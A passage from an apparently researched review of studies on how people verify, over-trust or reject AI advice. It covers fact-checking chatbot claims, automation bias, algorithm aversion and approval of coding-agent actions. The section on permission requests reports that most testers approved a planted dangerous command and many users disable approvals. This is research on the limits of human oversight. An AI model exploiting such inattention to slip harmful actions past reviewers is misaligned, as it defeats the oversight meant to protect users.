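The academics in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study often checked because something looked wrong, such as a claim that clashed with what they knew, a summary that didn't sound like the paper's authors, or a bold statement with no reference. One became suspicious because the chatbot had merged two items from a list in the original paper. These are reasonable reasons to check, but they all depend on the error being visible. They don't help with a false claim that fits what the reader expects, is written in the right style and has a plausible reference.

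People who are new to a topic have fewer expectations that an error could contradict. One participant accepted a method they didn't know, saying "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". Others recognised that they needed to take more care with unfamiliar material.

A chatbot's answer can also look relevant when it is not. Many responses opened by paraphrasing the user's request, so participants expected the rest to match it. The titles of the cited papers often seemed to fit too, and participants had to open the papers to see that they did not support the point. When participants noticed a mismatch, some suspected their own instructions and reread them before blaming the chatbot.

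A successful check can make people less careful about later suggestions. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up a quotation in the source and found it was genuine except for some text missing from the middle, then accepted the next two quotations without checking them. Six participants put off checking until they needed the material for a paper or other work, by which time they might have forgotten which claims were still unchecked.

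Six participants noticed inaccuracies and chose to let them pass, including one who saw that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" for "GPT-4v" and judged that it made no difference to the task. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also point out that thinking aloud reveals mainly conscious decisions. When someone accepts a claim without a second thought, an observer has nothing to record, so we learn more from the study about why people check than about why they don't.

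Checking only the answers that look odd gives people a misleading picture of how well they catch errors. Suppose 20 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong, and 20 answers look odd, of which 10 are wrong and 10 are right. Someone who checks those 20 finds that half are wrong and may well conclude that her instincts are good. But she has no way to know that the 80 answers she accepted contain another 10 errors. If she also checked 16 of those 80 at random, she would find about two errors and could estimate how many she was missing.

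### Whether checking improves the answer

The clearest evidence that checking can work comes from an experiment in which the right answer was easy to find. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), 917 people each answered nine questions about YouTube videos, in three rounds of three (8,253 answers in total). For each question, exactly one of three videos contained the answer. Some participants had only the videos, and the others also had an AI assistant, Gemini 3 Flash, that could process them. For one group, the assistant answered truthfully in the first two rounds and gave plausible but false answers in the third.

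The researchers recorded whether each person had watched most of the segment containing the answer. These are the results for the longer videos, which lasted between one and five minutes:

| | Right answers after watching the segment | Right answers without watching it |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 86% | 50% |
| **Truthful assistant** | 93% | 85% |
| **Assistant giving false answers** | 81% | about 20% |

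Watching the segment protected people almost completely from the assistant's false answers, but people gave about 60% of their answers in that round without watching it. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, a truthful one or a deceptive one.

Some people became suspicious and checked more often when the assistant gave false answers, but not nearly often enough to catch most of them. With the shorter videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the segment for 16% of questions when it was giving false answers, compared with 8% when it was truthful. With the longer videos, the shares were 14% and 10%. The assistant had just answered six questions in a row correctly, which gave people some reason to trust it.

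The table probably overstates the benefit of checking, because people chose whether to watch and the careful ones may have watched more. Many of those who watched were also not checking the assistant, because they watched before asking it anything or never asked. Even so, the 60-point difference in the bottom row is much larger than the 37-point difference among people with no AI, so carefulness alone is unlikely to explain it.

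A short video that is certain to contain the answer is an unusually good check. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could use the whole web, but it helped them much less. The fitted models imply that a typical participant was right about three times in four when the chatbot was right, but only about one time in seven when it was wrong. Participants who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate.

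This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. On plant biodiversity, for example, the right answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which one Wikipedia page also ranks above Colombia. Someone who searched could easily find a page that supported the chatbot's wrong answer. The result shows that web search is a weak check on errors that are common on the web, though searching may work better on errors that a chatbot has invented.

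People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest checking with other AI tools, but their data give only weak support for this. Individuals did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so people who consult several AIs may already be better at such questions. When the researchers analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, the link between consulting more AI sources and accuracy was significant only for the right ones. Consulting a second AI may have made people more confident in correct answers without helping them spot many errors.

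The experiment also gave some participants a warm chatbot, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!", and others a neutral one. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked. But in the fitted model, a typical participant's agreement with a wrong answer was about 35% with the neutral chatbot and 53% with the warm one. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance. A warm tone may therefore make people more inclined to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right.

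Checking did not clearly improve accuracy in the medical experiment either. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across Villavicencio and colleagues' four groups, with no significant differences. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half of the questions right. The researchers had chosen hard questions, and someone without medical training may find the right page and still misread it.

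Results from other studies of web search are also mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. They also cite a medical study in which web search improved the accuracy of people who had an AI, but they were still less accurate than people who had no AI.

### Checking by parts

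Some AI suggestions, such as a long proof, are beyond what the user could have produced, and rereading them may tell her little. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot in which students and academic staff solved four maths problems, with ChatGPT if they wished. In the last round, which had 23 participants and no control group, 48% got the hardest problem right, but about 83% believed their AI-aided answer was right and about 69% thought they could prove it.

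Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never find the prime factors of a 50-digit number can multiply the factors an AI suggests and see whether they give the right product. Verification is harder when a full check is too much work and the user can check only parts of the answer.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when checking parts is enough. It builds on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who questions it and checks its replies. The paper adapts this to a person who may carry out a check wrongly, which the classical verifier never does, and an AI that may fail to answer a fair question properly.

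The person accepts the claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI replies. Asking the AI to clarify something can help the person decide what to check next, but it doesn't count. If every check is equally good, then after n checks

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − k × d)ⁿ

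chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × k)ⁿ

Suppose a correctly performed check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, the person performs each check correctly 99% of the time, and the AI answers adequately 99% of the time. After five checks, the person would accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. With ten checks, the maximum for false claims would fall to 0.1%, but the minimum for true claims would also fall, to 82%, because the person or the AI could make a mistake on each extra check.

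A user can check an AI's multiplication of two matrices, which are large tables of numbers, without redoing it. Suppose the AI says that A times B equals C. The user picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time (d = 0.5). For 100 by 100 tables, ordinary matrix multiplication requires multiplying pairs of numbers a million times, while each test requires at most 30,000 such multiplications.

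Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with doing the whole multiplication by hand, given the same total effort. They assume that a person would do the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a false result could be as high as 6.2%, above their target of 5%. The five tests lower this to 3.3%. But this advantage depends on the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication. When they halve its assumed mental load, the full multiplication also meets the target.

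Their other example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser can list every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and check some at random against the records. If the schedule breaks only one of 20 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. Even if she makes no mistakes, she would need 59 random checks, some of them repeats, to bring her chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 once would be less work. Random checks save work only if a false claim would fail many of them. If every faulty schedule broke at least a fifth of its requirements, 14 random checks would be enough, however long the list.

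A few random checks will probably miss one bad step in a long proof, just as they would probably miss the one conflict in the schedule. One solution is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The user then has to make sure that the formal statement means what she intended, which is a much smaller job, though she can still get it wrong.

Random checks also help someone who usually checks what looks odd, because they are as likely to select a fluent error as a clumsy one. She can still check what looks suspicious. If she makes half of her checks at random, the guarantee holds with d cut in half, and her other checks may find additional errors.

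Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis has limits. It applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, and somebody has to justify the values of d, k and a for each task. Their formula for how effort and expertise affect a person's reliability is only an illustration. They also ran simulations, but language models played both roles, so the results don't show how reliably people would carry out the checks. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest in only some pairs of models.

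Experiments with people suggest k may be hard to keep high. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments but often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

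## Why people accept wrong suggestions without checking

People often accept an AI's wrong answer when an easy check would have exposed it, as many did in Møller and colleagues' video experiment. They can come to do this in at least three ways:

- They never form an answer of their own, so the suggestion has nothing to conflict with.
- They feel some doubt, but decide that the AI probably knows better or that a check isn't worth the effort.
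- They look closely at first, but pay less attention after many suggestions have turned out fine.

People may accept a wrong suggestion without checking because they have no answer of their own, because they think a check isn't worth the effort, or because their attention has faded. A record of their final choices looks the same in all three cases, but the causes call for different responses. People with no answer of their own have no doubts, so advising them to heed their doubts won't help. Those who think a check isn't worth the effort may change their minds if the stakes rise, while those whose attention has faded may not realize that it has.

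### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and check it too little, causes two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, calls them errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she recalls a healthy woman because an AI flagged the scan. She makes an error of omission if she misses a cancer because the AI didn't flag it.

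Complacency means watching a system less closely than one should because it usually works. For example, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* didn't notice that their navigation system had malfunctioned until the ship ran aground.

The ideas of complacency and automation bias both grew out of aviation. As autopilots and warning systems took over more cockpit work, safety researchers worried that crews would stop watching equipment that almost never failed. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in research on how people, including pilots, use automated aids. Complacency corresponds to fading attention, while automation bias is broader because a person can give advice too much weight for any of the three reasons above.

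### Trick questions with an unreliable AI

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with a total of 1,372 participants, in which an AI was secretly wrong about half the time. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

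Participants with AI access could choose whether to use a GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the AI randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one for each puzzle, with a short explanation. The first experiment compared participants who had AI access with a group that had none. In the second, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. In the last two experiments, everyone also solved one puzzle without the AI, for comparison.

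| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Experiment 3, no pay or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Experiment 3, pay and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These figures include puzzles on which people had the AI but didn't ask it. In the first experiment, they asked it about just over half of the puzzles. When they did ask, they usually gave the AI's answer:

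| | Followed right suggestions | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 93% | 80% |
| **Experiment 2, no time limit** | 80% | 75% |
| **Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle** | 67% | 72% |
| **Experiment 3, no pay or feedback** | 88% | 80% |
| **Experiment 3, pay and feedback** | 92% | 58% |

Accounts of this research give both 73% and about 80% as the share of wrong suggestions that people followed. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone, while the 73% pools all three, including the people who received pay and feedback and followed fewer wrong suggestions. Both figures count only the puzzles on which a person asked the AI and it was wrong. The first experiment's share falls to about 42% if it also counts the puzzles on which the AI had a wrong suggestion ready but the person didn't ask for it.

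Even these figures overstate how often the AI caused wrong answers, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. In the first experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles. People consulted the AI on 53% of the puzzles. If accuracy on the rest was unaffected, the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27% of the puzzles where people consulted it. People followed 80 of every 100 wrong suggestions, so by this estimate they would have got about 53 of those 80 puzzles wrong without the AI.

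People with the AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 in the group without it. Their accuracy was only about 5 percentage points higher, at roughly 51%, because the AI's wrong answers cancelled much of the benefit of its right ones. People who happened to receive more wrong suggestions were not detectably less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, the ratings were about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. More confident answers were still more often right, so people still had some sense of when they were right.

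People with a 30-second time limit consulted the AI slightly less often than people without one (50% of puzzles against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often, although Shaw and Nave had predicted that people in a hurry would rely on it more. The limit mainly made people worse at the puzzles, lowering accuracy by 11 to 14 points whether the AI was right, wrong or absent. People who rejected a wrong suggestion had less time left to find the right answer.

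Pay and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected, from 20% to 42%, and people also followed slightly more of the right ones. Part of the gain came from people trying harder in general, since accuracy rose by 22 points on the puzzle without AI and by 15 points when the AI was wrong. Everyone who got paid also got feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

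People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to correct those answers.

### Whether "cognitive surrender" is new

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. They say it also differs from automation bias, which concerns specific errors, because a person who surrenders stops deliberating altogether and may come to regard the AI's reasoning as her own.

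Despite this contrast, the definitions overlap. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), which proposes ways to measure dependence on AI, includes reduced checking in its description of automation bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, describes cognitive surrender as an especially consequential form of misplaced reliance.

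The experiments also measured something close to automation bias. Shaw and Nave counted following a wrong suggestion, an error of commission, as surrender and correcting one as offloading, whatever the person was thinking. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, got 10 cents and then saw that the AI agreed would count as having surrendered, although she had deliberated. Because Shaw and Nave didn't ask for a first answer, their results can't separate people who never formed one from people who gave theirs up or already agreed with the AI.

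Shaw and Nave see the third experiment as a test between the two ideas. If people defer only because they think the AI is accurate, feedback that exposes its errors should make them defer less. It did, but they still followed 58% of wrong suggestions. That is weak evidence for a separate phenomenon, because each person had the AI available for only six puzzles and saw at most a few of its mistakes. Someone who starts out believing that the AI is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen ten of its answers, could still sensibly estimate its accuracy at 75% after seeing three right answers and three wrong ones.

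Surrender is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about how automation bias arises with chatbots, which can supply a complete answer before the user starts thinking, something cockpit alarms rarely did. A better test would have the AI give wrong answers that hardly anyone reaches alone, such as 35 cents for the ball. People who gave that answer would almost certainly have taken it from the AI, and researchers could ask them to explain it to see whether they had thought about it at all.

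Following an AI without much thought can also be reasonable. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. In their first experiment, they made the AI answer half of the puzzles wrongly, but a person who always copied it would still have got about half right, slightly more than the 46% that people managed alone. Anyone who assumed that GPT-4o was working normally had even more reason to copy it.

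This defence is weaker where checking is easy. Anyone who puts the ball at 10 cents can add up the prices and see within seconds that the total is wrong, because it comes to $1.20. In the earlier cost model, such a check has a tiny c and an r close to 1, so it is worthwhile even if the AI is right 95% of the time, provided the person cares about the result. People in the first experiment had little reason to care, because they earned nothing for accuracy. In the third, those who did have a reason solved 64% of puzzles alone, so always copying an AI that was right half the time would have lowered their accuracy. The case for deferring also doesn't justify the rise in people's confidence, which was more than twice the rise in their accuracy in the first experiment.

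### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Without AI, a person who doesn't know an answer can guess or admit that she doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having an AI available affects that admission. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer.

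The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. In the first experiment, people could ask the model each question. In the other experiments, they saw one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier.

In the second experiment (310 participants), people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across the groups that had no money at stake and whose answers the researchers scored for accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, participants also rated their confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

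The fourth experiment shows where the extra errors came from. Some participants had nothing at stake, while others gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI, nothing at stake** | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| **AI available, nothing at stake** | 11 | 2 | 87 |
| **No AI, money at stake** | 27 | 41 | 32 |
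| **AI available, money at stake** | 16 | 8 | 76 |

With nothing at stake, access to the AI added 47 wrong answers per hundred questions. On balance, 30 of them replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. The 30 fit the idea that people who have no answer take whatever the AI offers. That idea can't explain the 17, because those people would have answered correctly without the AI, if only by guessing. Some probably gave up an answer they already had, while others asked the AI before trying to remember.

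Having money at stake made people more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more right. With these payments, answering made sense only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the figures in the table, people without AI still lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with it lost about 36. They could have avoided any loss by declining every time.

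The AI's answer affected people even when they had not asked for it. In the fifth experiment, the answer appeared automatically beside each question, like an AI summary in a search engine. When nothing was at stake, people declined to answer 35% of questions without AI and 1% with it. When money was at stake, they declined 39% without AI and 7% with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants could still have believed it was reliable, since they got no feedback and no warning that it would fail on these questions. Someone who knows from experience that chatbots answer most factual questions correctly has good reason to prefer the chatbot's answer to "I don't know". The results show what people do when an AI fails unexpectedly, and the fall in accuracy does not measure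 the usual effect of having one. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest questions but were frequently right on the others. Following one of those models just as readily might have raised people's scores.

The scoring may exaggerate the effects somewhat. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so some of the people who seemed to decline to answer may just have been making no effort, and an AI gives such people something to copy. The researchers also accepted vague answers. For a question about the vehicle a character drives, "a car" counted as right, but Step 3.5 Flash wrongly named a Fiat 500, so a person could lose a point by replacing a vague guess with the AI's more specific one.

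The confidence that wrong answers gave people is still surprising, because a suggestion that contradicts someone's hunch should normally make them less confident. People given advice usually move only about a third of the way towards it, according to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite. But people can discount advice this way only if they already have an opinion, and many of these participants probably had none. The experiments did not record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer, so they can't show how many had a hunch.

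### Doubts that people set aside

People sometimes accept a suggestion even though they have noticed a reason not to. Some academics studied by Visani Scozzi and colleagues let inaccuracies pass because they thought the errors didn't matter, and some students studied by Jones and colleagues came to believe that the AI knew better. Acting on a doubt can also take too long.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents, programs that write code and take actions such as running commands and changing files. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others agreed somewhat more, as did those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work. Both correlations were weak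 (0.21 and 0.24), and the survey can't show which came first.

If such code passes its tests and a fault would be easy to fix, it can be sensible for a developer to accept it rather than spend an afternoon rewriting it. But a mistake may affect other people instead of her, and if it does affect her, she may regret accepting the code. In the same survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like their own.

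Higher stakes should make people act on more of their doubts, and the payments in both sets of experiments had that effect. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a similar result from an older study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their accuracy. Raising the stakes helps less if a person has no doubts to act on, which may be why people with money at stake still declined so few of the film questions.

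### One approval after another

The puzzles and film questions came in sets of six or seven, but a developer working with a coding agent may have to approve hundreds of actions in a day, nearly all of them harmless. The agent can pause before each command until the developer approves or rejects it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans for a whole task. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading. That rate alone is weak evidence, though. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands will approve 99.9%. Plans also give people more to disagree with, and people may reject a plan just to ask for a change.

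A test with a known right answer is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

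Fading attention could explain the drop from 17% to 5%. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks. Both findings apply to a developer who gets her fiftieth request in the middle of a job. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

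Fading attention also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work. Others may not have understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

That last possibility makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The testers were paid to work on someone else's task and had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what was being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because poor human review supports the decision it announced with these figures, which was to replace most of these requests with an automated check by default. Developers guarding their own projects might do considerably better, but they would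 have to catch several times as many of these commands to stop even half.

Skimming can be a reasonable response to many harmless requests. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a developer will spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command she finds. Whether that time is well spent depends on the harm she prevents, which could be the loss of a company's database or just a temporary file. A long run of harmless commands is a good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. But it doesn't make a plainly destructive command any safer, and a developer who has stopped reading won't notice one.

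Many users go further and stop permission requests from appearing. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. These users have accepted a whole class of suggestions in advance. That may be sound for a developer working on a disposable copy of a project, but it also covers commands she hasn't anticipated.

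In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

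Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check than a permission request because it stays on the screen and the developer can return to it. To answer a permission request, she has to predict what an action will do while she is in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected line-by-line records of code changes were more careful about four of the seven types of action, perhaps because those records gave them something concrete to look at.

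Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't only because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more. Hearing about problems is unlikely to make people careless, but developers who take more risks may run into more problems.

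The survey relies on self-reports, and developers can report a decision not to read certain requests more easily than a lapse in attention, which they would first have to notice. They may therefore approve requests without close review more often than they say, though this may do no harm when the actions are familiar and low-risk.

### Interrupting instead of approving

An experienced user may stop approving every step but keep watching the work as a whole. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for signs of this in records of Claude Code sessions. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a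 question or gets interrupted.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat every automatic approval as complacency. But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by rejecting a request, while one who has turned the requests off has to interrupt it. People who use the product long enough to become experienced may also differ from those who give up early.

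People seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the task done. In the list reproduced in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), and only 34% mentioned stopping a risky or destructive command.

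A misunderstanding can unfold over several minutes, which gives a user who is watching the agent time to notice and correct it. But a command that deletes files may finish before the user has read it, so they can prevent the damage only by checking the command before it runs.

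## When people reject or override the AI

People also turn down suggestions they should have followed. Some rejections are complete, as when a radiologist dismisses an alert. When the answer is a number, a person can partly reject a suggestion by moving their own estimate only part of the way towards it.

### Moving part of the way

Psychologists measure partial rejection by the weight of advice:

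weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a woman estimates that a repair will cost $100, an AI suggests $140, and she settles on $110. She moved $10 of the $40 toward the AI's estimate, so her weight of advice is 10/40 = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its answer. An average of 0.25 across many people could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way, or that one person in four adopted the advice while the rest ignored it.

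The right weight depends on how accurate each side is. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, then

best weight = (her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (the AI's typical error)²]

If she and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5, which gives the average of the two. If her typical error is $20 and the AI's is $10, the best weight is 400/500 = 0.8, which gives $132. Using that weight every time would cut her typical error to about $9. If she moved only a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate, her typical error would be about $15, so she would do better by copying the AI.

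People tend to move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, according to earlier research reviewed in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). This usually makes them less accurate than if they averaged the advice with their own estimate. One explanation is that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. The woman remembers what a similar repair cost last year, but she can't see the reasons behind the $140 figure. Logg and colleagues cite work that attributes the habit to egocentrism instead, along with evidence that people overrate their own judgement compared with their peers'. Both accounts may be true. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people agree more with an AI, as the first account would predict, but this happened even when the AI was wrong.

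### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank in the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

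The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw the results of 15 practice forecasts by the model, one saw the results of their own, one saw both, and one skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten predictions would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. People who had seen the model's results chose it less often, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who hadn't seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

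The model was not very accurate, however. It missed by 22 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants. If the students' ranks were evenly spread, guessing the 50th percentile every time would have missed by about 25. People who concluded that the model was poor had reason to, but using it was still better than relying on their own estimates.

In two later studies, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half of theirs. Seeing the model's results still made people less willing to use it, but the published statistics imply that this effect was less than half as large as in the earlier studies. The later studies also differed in recruiting people online and paying them for only one forecast.

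Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In each of their main experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Everyone doing a given task got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels could be true, because the algorithm averaged many people's guesses.

| Task | Weight of advice labelled "people" | Weight of advice labelled "algorithm" |
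|---|---|---|
| **Guess a person's weight from a photo** | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Forecast a song's chart position** | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| **Predict whether someone will like a date** | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| **Guess a person's weight (new sample)** | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The researchers call this algorithm appreciation. It surprised their colleagues, who on average had predicted that people would give more weight to human advice in the dating task. But people can prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still use it too little. The advice in the first experiment was the average of 415 guesses and only one pound off. People should have given it a weight close to 1, but even those who thought it came from an algorithm moved less than halfway toward it.

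The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people who had seen a model make mistakes would still use its forecasts instead of their own. Logg and colleagues mostly tested whether people relied more on an algorithm or on other people, and participants had not seen either make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also point out that participants in the Dietvorst studies who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than they chose the human.

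### What tips the balance

Seeing an AI make mistakes puts people off less when the mistakes are small. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people chose between an AI and a human forecaster, and their aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error got smaller or the human's got larger.

People are also more reluctant to give up their own judgement than someone else's. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any past results, participants preferred the algorithm less strongly if the alternative was their own estimate rather than someone else's. Expertise seems to have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

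Whether people reject AI also depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, for example when forecasting product sales. Patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI is better at identifying skin cancer, because they feel that their own circumstances matter.

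Aversion to AI and appreciation of it both vary across people and situations. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a slight aversion on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They consider this aversion strongly dependent on context, fast-changing and often a product of how researchers study it. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in various settings split about evenly. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

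An AI can also make people less likely to reject its advice by showing understanding, even if the advice is no more accurate. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) gave 462 working adults six questions and had the AI recommend whichever answer they had not chosen. For some participants, the AI also acknowledged their point of view and called their first answer understandable. This raised the odds of switching by about 50% when the first answer was right and 80% when it was wrong, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The acknowledgement therefore made people more willing to follow bad advice, as the chatbot's warmth did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

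Letting people adjust the output can also reduce rejection. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Their changes often make the forecasts worse, but limiting the size of the changes limits the damage. Someone who can move a forecast by at most five points can add at most five points to its error, which may be worth accepting if they would otherwise have ignored a much better model.

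### The broken leg

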